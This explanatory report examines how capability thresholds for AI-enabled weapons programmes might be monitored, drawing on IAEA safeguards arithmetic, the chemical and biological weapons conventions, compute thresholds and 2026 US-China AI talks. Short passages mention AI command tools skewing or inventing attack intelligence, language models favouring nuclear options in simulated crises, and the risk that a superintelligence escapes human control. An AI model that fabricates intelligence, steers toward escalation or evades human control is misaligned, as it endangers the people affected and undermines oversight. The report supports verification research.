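# Monitoring capability thresholds for AI-enabled weapons programmes

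## What is monitored, and who does it today

Capability monitoring, a branch of arms control and nonproliferation, tracks how close a state or group is to having a dangerous weapon. A capability threshold is an agreed level of ability, in a model or a programme, that triggers an obligation, an alarm or a response. For nuclear and chemical weapons, international inspectors do much of the monitoring by accounting for materials and visiting the plants that handle them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes monitoring harder because a weapons programme can now get part of its research and planning from software, which leaves few physical traces. Outsiders need a way to learn, in time to act, that a programme has crossed a dangerous threshold with the help of AI.

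As of December 2026, no treaty body has a mandate to monitor when an AI-enabled weapons programme crosses a capability threshold. Inspectors account for nuclear material and chemicals, export officials license AI chips, and AI companies and a few government institutes test models. Intelligence agencies collect what they can on all of this, but nobody designed these efforts to work together.

### Three meanings of "AI-enabled weapons"

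The phrase covers three situations, and each calls for a different kind of monitoring.

One thing monitored is the use of AI to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though the finished weapon may contain no AI. An AI-enabled weapons programme, in this sense, is an effort by a state or group to build or improve a weapon in which AI does a material part of the work. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is a year-long study of this case, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It draws on a survey of and interviews with weapons specialists, and on a workshop with people from government, academia and industry. Bajema and Zarka argue that a model can help directly only where someone has already turned the relevant work into data, or where machines already carry out the process. Laboratories store pathogen genomes as computer files, for instance, but delivering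 a weapon and keeping control of it remain largely physical problems. They concluded that AI was making parts of weapons development more efficient while many of the old barriers stayed in place. They also separated capability from intent, since an actor who could use AI to build a weapon may have no reason to. Their evidence is expert judgement, because there are few historical cases to study, and it dates from September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the study is a better guide to where AI could matter than to how much it matters now.

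AI can also be part of a weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets, or part of military command, such as software that analyses early-warning data and suggests options to a commander. In War on the Rocks, analysts of US-China relations describe how such tools could skew or invent intelligence about an impending nuclear attack, and cite research in which language models tended to favour nuclear options in simulated crises. The usual proposed remedies are rules about who makes decisions. To verify them, an outsider would have to examine another state's command procedures, which is a different task from counting materials or chips.

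The last meaning covers a general-purpose model so capable that having it at all is a strategic danger, with no particular weapon involved. One worry is what its owner could do to rivals. The War on the Rocks analysts quote President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins." Another is that the owner might lose control of it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

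What follows covers AI help with weapons development and the possession of very capable models. The two overlap, since a model capable enough to alarm strategists would probably also be useful to a weapons laboratory, but the signs to look for differ. Building a very capable model takes large data centres, but a small group seeking help with a weapon may need only an account with an AI company or a downloaded model. AI in military command is included mainly because recent diplomacy has dealt with it alongside the other two.

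### The existing weapons regimes

Governments have set up five sets of arrangements to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and only two have a permanent inspectorate.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a press release on the treaty's 2026 review. The treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep this promise through safeguards, which use accounting, inspection and analysis to try to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful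 use. The safeguards are based on the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that could make one explosive device. Over 140 states have also brought into force an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Neither the safeguards nor the Additional Protocol covers a state's AI models. The treaty is also under strain. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, as Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recorded. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributed the failure mainly to a dispute over a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance. States' obligations to accept inspection remain in force despite the lack of consensus.

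The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, and its inspectors routinely visit industrial plants that handle chemicals on the convention's lists. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

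Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. No one inspects members for compliance. A small support unit in Geneva collects annual declarations, which many members do not file, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The lack of inspections matters for AI in particular. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a preview of the November 2026 summit, lists bioweapons built with AI assistance among the risks that worry both Washington and Beijing.

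The three treaties bind states, while Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, addresses non-state actors. It obliges every UN member to withhold support from non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such efforts at home, and to secure and control the relevant materials. A committee of the Council reviews governments' reports on their own laws but has no inspectors.

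The export control groups are informal associations of supplier countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each grants or refuses licences under its own law. The groups do not carry out inspections, and China belongs to only one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The strictest controls on AI chips are US rules rather than any group's list. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should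 involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Training, chips and weights

Extending monitoring to AI has to start from how developers make and run a model. In conventional programming, people write the rules that a computer follows. In machine learning, as Bajema and Zarka explain, people supply large amounts of data and a desired kind of output, and the system works out its own statistical rules. This process, called training, adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or work through a long task as an agent.

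Both run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into a model. Analysts often express the capacity of a data centre in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, then 30,000 H100s need about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, to complete 10^26 operations:

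10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds

A project of that size needs a building, a large power supply and a lot of hardware from a few manufacturers. This is why many proposals use training compute as a measurable proxy for capability, which is hard to measure directly, and why some laws already set thresholds in FLOP.

The proxy fits very capable models much better than it fits weapons programmes. A weapons team may only need to run inference on a model that somebody else trained, which can take little computing. How far the developer can monitor or stop this use then depends largely on who holds the weights, the model's trained parameters. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, it can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see what those users do or recall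 the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

### What governments have agreed about AI

The most advanced arrangement between governments is a set of talks between the United States and China. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. The first session took place in September within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session.

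Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) closely matches the White House account, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology and not a particular level of capability. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, so it is unclear whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network or a laboratory that gets dangerous help from a chatbot. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would owe the other.

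An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The comparison is fairly encouraging about crisis communication. The two governments used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 they agreed to add permanent risk reduction centres, whose role later grew to include cyber incidents. But such measures do not always last. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information that another one, the Vienna Document, called for. The analysis's most useful point for monitoring is that a departure from agreed habits can itself serve as early warning, though the US-China channel has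 no established habits yet.

Bessent set out a somewhat more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Such an exchange comes closer to capability monitoring than anything else under discussion, although sharing a test method would not oblige either government to share results.

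Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but the passage on AI did not mention military decisions. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it covers AI in military command and would not limit AI help with weapons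 development or the training of more capable models. Neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance.

There is little sign of anything firmer since. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but public reporting in the following week does not make clear whether it did. On 3 December the White House met companies that had signed its domestic AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This arrangement does not involve other governments. Britain hopes to use its coming G20 presidency to negotiate an international AI safety pact, according to a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για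 το AI*, but few people know what form the pact would take. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

A working system would have to connect several tasks that governments now do separately or not at all. Governments would need to set a threshold that both sides can recognise, count the inputs, chiefly chips and data centres, and search for any that a state has not declared. They would also need to check what the declared chips are doing and test what the resulting models can do, including whether they help with weapons work. If the evidence indicated that a state had crossed the threshold, they would have to respond with anything from a diplomatic query to the sabotage that some strategists propose. The IAEA has set thresholds, counted stocks and checked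 use for nuclear material for decades.

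## How nuclear inspectors turn a danger into a number

Because no instrument can measure how close a state is to a nuclear weapon, the IAEA monitors the material a weapon needs, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This material is hard to make, and its radiation makes it detectable. The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which allows checks on all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Inspectors look for missing declared material, secret production at declared plants, and material or plants that the state never declared.

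### Amounts and deadlines

The standard agreement, published in 1972, provides for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it defines neither phrase. Diversion means moving material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts how an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977 for the amount of material, the detection time, the probability of detection and the tolerable rate of false alarms. The group described these figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The agency accepted them as such and later wrote them into its glossary.

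The IAEA's current glossary (2022) sets the significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. The uranium figures cover only the uranium-235, so a significant quantity of natural uranium weighs about 10 tonnes. All of these quantities include an allowance for material lost in processing.

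The deadlines follow from a second estimate, the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. If that takes a few weeks, a yearly inspection comes too late. The agency assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. The estimates leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly.

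| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds or mixtures | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

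Separated plutonium has the shortest deadline because it is nearly ready for use. A state must first separate the plutonium in irradiated fuel, meaning fuel that has been in a reactor, from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

The two columns match only loosely in the top rows. Cochran finds it puzzling that the agency allows itself a month to detect a diversion when a state could finish metal components in 7 to 10 days. Cochran also considers a month much too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could hardly write a report and get it through the agency's board to the Security Council in that time. The two complaints are compatible because the goal limits how long a diversion can go undetected but does not guarantee time to respond. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) shows that the profession still held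 a broad range of views on the right amount of warning.

The agency also does not always meet its goals. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the timeliness goal at 85%, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017). Cochran blamed tight budgets and member states' resistance for inspections being less frequent than the goals implied.

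### From declaration to balance

A state first declares the design of each nuclear plant to the agency, which divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves or stays. Before 1992, a state could send the design of a new plant as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The agency's board then changed the rule, and states now have to send early design information as soon as they decide to build. Once the plant is running, the operator records every receipt and shipment, and the state sends the figures to the agency. The running total is called the book inventory, the amount of material that should be there.

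The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, by measuring the material on site and listing it item by item. Inspectors arrive at the same time or shortly afterwards and check the list with their own measurements. They count and weigh the containers, measure the radiation coming through their walls, and send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

They rarely measure everything. The number of items to check comes from a sampling formula:

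n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the risk inspectors accept of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items someone would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The plutonium from four cans would make a significant quantity, so D is 4. Inspectors have to check 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four emptied cans, and 32 for a 50% chance. Someone might instead take a little from many cans, so inspectors also measure some cans much more precisely.

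Between visits the agency relies on containment and surveillance. Inspectors put seals on containers, doors and reactor vessels, and leave cameras and radiation monitors running. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. Others are single-use devices with unique markings that inspectors compare with their records. These measures are meant to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured a container last year and its seal is intact, they can usually accept last year's result.

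The operator and the agency then close the balance for the period:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

If an area starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and ends with 547 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. Where the material consists of separate numbered items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or diversion. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes and filters. The result can even be negative, an apparent gain. Inspectors of these plants therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

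### A large plant, worked through

Take a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, and suppose that it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% when a plant of this type closes its balance, compared with 0.2% for uranium enrichment. That gives:

standard error = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Even if nobody has taken anything, the balance will miss zero by more than 80 kg about one year in three. To hold false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to disregard any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would then raise the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. To detect a loss 95% of the time, it has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors:

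smallest loss reliably detected = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 significant quantities

The loss of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The agency now typically sets the false alarm rate at about 1%, which raises the smallest reliably detectable loss in this example to 318 kg.

Calculations for real plants give similar figures. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put the threshold for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant at 246 kg with one inventory a year. Lyman argued that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms to improve detection, as airport security does. In the example, however, even a false alarm every fifth year would lower the threshold only to about 199 kg. The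 size of the plant matters more. An older study held by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that inspectors could meet the goals for detecting sudden diversions at fuel plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year.

More frequent balances help because less material passes through in each period. The example plant handles about 154 kg a week, and the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 5 kg, which is below one significant quantity. But a full inventory takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs. This method is called near-real-time accountancy, and the estimates add further errors. A diverter could also take 8 kg over a year at about 150 g a week, which is far too little to show in any one weekly balance.

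Lyman's cases show how long a discrepancy can last even without a known diversion. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, powder collected inside the sealed work boxes, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator resisted the agency's request to cut the boxes open until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 announced that the figure was below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, the operator described near-real-time accountancy as fully operational in 2001. A broken pipe there later leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed an anomaly in March 2005, before any safety alarm revealed the leak, but about eight months after it began.

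Seals and cameras compensate for part of this weakness because they detect movement rather than a shortfall. Measurement error may hide the loss of eight kilograms, but somebody still has to open a vessel or carry a container past a monitored exit. Seals also keep earlier measurements valid, so inspectors can concentrate on material still in process. But as the glossary implies, a broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that material is missing, so inspectors have to measure it again. This works well in a store of numbered cans, but in a large reprocessing plant they must again rely on a balance that cannot exclude the loss of 30 significant quantities. Lyman adds that the team behind Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success above all to full cooperation by the state and the operator, which inspectors could not count on in a hostile state.

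### Iraq and the whole state

This arithmetic covers only declared material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party with a comprehensive agreement, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency had inspected Iraq's declared reactors and fuel for years and found nothing missing, and its accounts could balance because they did not include the secret plants.

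The agency already had the right and the duty to see that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, but its inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures, and the Model Additional Protocol provided the legal authority for the rest in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports on its uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research, manufacture of nuclear equipment and exports of certain items, and it gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which enrichment plants can hardly avoid releasing. Cochran quotes Miller's view that this technique dramatically improved the agency's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants.

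The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its earlier criteria prescribed the same checks for every plant of a given type, in any country. Now a team of analysts compares a state's declarations with inspection results and other information, such as satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and reports from other governments. The analysts also map acquisition paths, the plausible series of steps by which the state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. A path might combine spent fuel from a declared reactor with a secret plant to process it. The analysts use the state's technical abilities, not its intentions, to decide where inspectors should look hardest. The IAEA (2014) assured its members that the approach created no new rights or obligations and that material accountancy would stay at the core.

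Each year the IAEA draws a formal conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw it only if the state has an Additional Protocol in force and inspectors have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. It may then relax some routine checks, including the timeliness goals. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 182 states had comprehensive agreements and that 137 of these also had the protocol. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. The work behind the year's conclusions included more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

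Even the broader conclusion means only that analysts found no sign of a secret programme. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure the discovery of every undeclared site. Inspectors also need access. The IAEA (2025) recorded that they lost it in Iran when attacks on the country's nuclear sites began in June 2025. They had only partly regained it by November, according to an IAEA (2025) statement to its board.

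### Is eight kilograms too much?

Some critics think the agency's central number, the significant quantity, is too high. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a technically capable state needs far less material for a weapon. They proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure.

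Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, replies that the agency defines the number cautiously, as the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore says people misread it when they take it for the minimum that a bomb requires or the approximate amount in one. On this reading, the significant quantity is an accounting unit that the agency uses to decide how much to inspect and how often. The Department of Energy has a different figure because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often. The underfunded agency could not easily afford these, and its members would have to pay for them.

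The reply explains what the number is for, but a smaller diversion could still be dangerous. Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon while staying under the threshold. A lower value would help more in some facilities than in others. In a store of sealed cans, where inspectors can detect the loss of a single can, it would tighten the check considerably. In the 8,000 kg plant, it would not change what the balance can detect, because the limit is 263 kg whether one calls it 33 significant quantities or 263. The number is a compromise between physics, measurement and money, and it has stayed in use for decades because states could plan inspections around it.

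### Which tools carry over to AI

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" has been popular with politicians and AI executives, but critics have often dismissed it because the technologies differ so much. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's individual tools rather than the institution as a whole. The paper lists 24 tools, sorted by whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own inspections, or other sources. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in model development and in computing hardware, then assesses how technically complex the equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three tools in detail and gives them very different ratings.

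Open-source collection received a high rating, mainly because independent researchers could build a version for AI without permission from any government or company. The IAEA has a database that searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new material twice a day, including news, scientific articles and social media posts. Software tags each entry by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and estimates how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for the countries they follow, which may take five minutes to an hour a day. A version for AI could gather model releases, research papers, patents and data on hardware shipments.

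Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium. Since 1993 states have been able to tell the IAEA about material and trade that their agreements do not require them to report. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests that they also report incidents, known cases of misuse and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This would not require a new institution, but the companies would decide what to disclose. Krawec expects them to report partly because of the threat of legislation.

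Hardware inventories received a low rating. In nuclear inspections, an itemised list follows each physical inventory. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it would require a body with the power to demand and check such lists, and none exists.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, which is a poor guide to how much it would reveal. Ranking the tools by what they would reveal gives quite a different order. Nuclear safeguards are based on the inventory, and inspectors use open sources to check whether the other information is consistent. Without inventories or inspections, an AI database would have nothing firm to compare its news reports with, and it would be weakest against a government that kept its programme secret. Krawec's broader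 recommendation partly answers this objection because it calls for combining open sources, voluntary disclosure and third-party checks, as the IAEA does with its own streams of information, but the tools that are ready to use now are the ones a state could most easily evade.

A new inspectorate would remove the institutional obstacle, but AI would still have no equivalent of plutonium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it in a specialised plant. Inspectors can weigh it and identify it by its radiation. Experts disagree about whether a weapon needs closer to 1 kg or 8 kg, but they agree that a gram is not enough.

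Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls them the fundamental substrate of AI development. Inspectors could count them, but no particular number of chips makes a model dangerous. Better training methods and faster hardware keep reducing the number needed for a given ability, and users of an open-weight model need none for training. The paper says governments should ideally restrict AI according to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but it uses training compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood. The IAEA's experts could work out a quantity and a deadline from what a weapon requires, whereas a compute threshold is based on a quantity that happens to be measurable.

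The model itself fits the balance equation worst of all, because a thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place. An inventory taken the next day would show nothing missing, whereas a theft of plutonium would leave less in the store.

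## Chemical and biological weapons: dual use, purchases and small groups

Checking a laboratory's stock may not reveal a theft of bacteria, much as checking a developer's files may not reveal that a model was copied, because a thief can grow a large culture from a trace. Toxic chemicals are easier to weigh, but industry uses many of them in thousands of tonnes, so a shortfall of a few kilograms at one plant would mean little. Governments therefore based the chemical and biological weapons conventions on the purpose of holding a substance.

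### Purpose before quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers a new poison as soon as somebody invents it. In October 2026 Britain said Russia had very probably used the toxin epibatidine on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, a speech by the British foreign ministry (FCDO). Epibatidine is not on any of the convention's lists, but poisoning someone with it would still break the convention.

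Inspectors cannot measure purpose, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers organic chemicals that are not on any of these lists.

| Category | A state declares a site above | Routine inspections apply above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close precursors, with almost no civilian use | Any amount, or 100 g a year for medical and research laboratories | All declared facilities |
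| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited civilian use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

The chemical negotiators based these thresholds on industrial use, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity is based on what a weapon requires. They set low thresholds for chemicals that few firms need and high ones where a low threshold would have covered thousands of ordinary plants. Thirty tonnes therefore does not indicate how much of a chemical is dangerous, since a group planning a single attack would need far less. The Schedule 3 declarations also cover the plants that produce a chemical but not the customers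 who use it.

Inspectors give 48 hours' notice of a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 and unlisted plants. They compare the plant's records with the declaration, check that the equipment suits the stated process, and may take samples, mainly to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Before the Covid pandemic it carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, with several thousand sites eligible, so an ordinary plant may wait a decade or more between visits.

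For sites that a state has not declared, the convention relies on challenge inspections. The host has no right to refuse one, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The host may cover equipment and lock away papers, but it must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their reaching the country. Those four and a half days are a short time to remove every chemical trace from a plant, but they would be ample for deleting a model or moving it to another data centre.

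No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observe that states do not use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser also risks exposing its intelligence sources, finding nothing, or provoking a request in return. After the Novichok nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury in 2018, Britain instead invited OPCW experts to its own territory. They confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not say who had made it. For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring of computing detects an anomaly, so that no government has to make an accusation. States would then have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly and accept some inspections triggered by false alarms.

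Syria shows the risk of relying on declarations. It joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. According to the FCDO, another 42 munitions from the old programme were destroyed in August 2026, more than a year after the fall of the Assad government.

### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has the same general purpose criterion. *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a CBW Events bulletin on the convention's meetings, explains that the ban therefore extends to pathogens nobody has yet discovered. The ban would also cover a pathogen that an AI model designed.

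When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in the early 1970s, the United States had already renounced its biological weapons, many officials doubted that such weapons had much military value, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. The negotiators settled for letting member states complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

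Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required declarations of certain laboratories and plants, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the measures were too weak to catch violators but intrusive enough to endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work. These objections conflict, because more effective inspections would also have revealed more. Many governments thought a weak protocol was better than none, but the talks required consensus, so they stopped.

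Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In December 2025 the group failed to adopt a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and it added more sessions. By February 2026 delegations agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group, open to all members, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. Some insisted that only legally binding measures can work. The United States wanted verification to cover only the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy their stocks, while others wanted it to cover much more, including the promise to share technology for peaceful use.

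By the end of the August session, negotiators had settled almost all of the text on what the verification talks might cover. The convention's support unit calculated that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the whole draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The deal is less secure than that figure suggests, because each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the complete report, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The dispute over export restrictions, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singled out, has lasted for decades. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Success would lead to further talks about verification, so inspectors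 remain years away at best. The chair has warned that if the session fails, some decisions could have to wait for the 2032 review conference.

The draft would also create a science and technology mechanism that reports to members every year. It could become the first treaty body with a standing task of tracking AI's effects on biology, although it would only advise governments and would not carry out inspections. President Trump went further in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI verification system for the convention. *A very thin gruel indeed*, an analysis on a disarmament researcher's blog, The Trench, was sceptical because a real initiative would be expected to come with a concept note, a working paper or an official's explanation.

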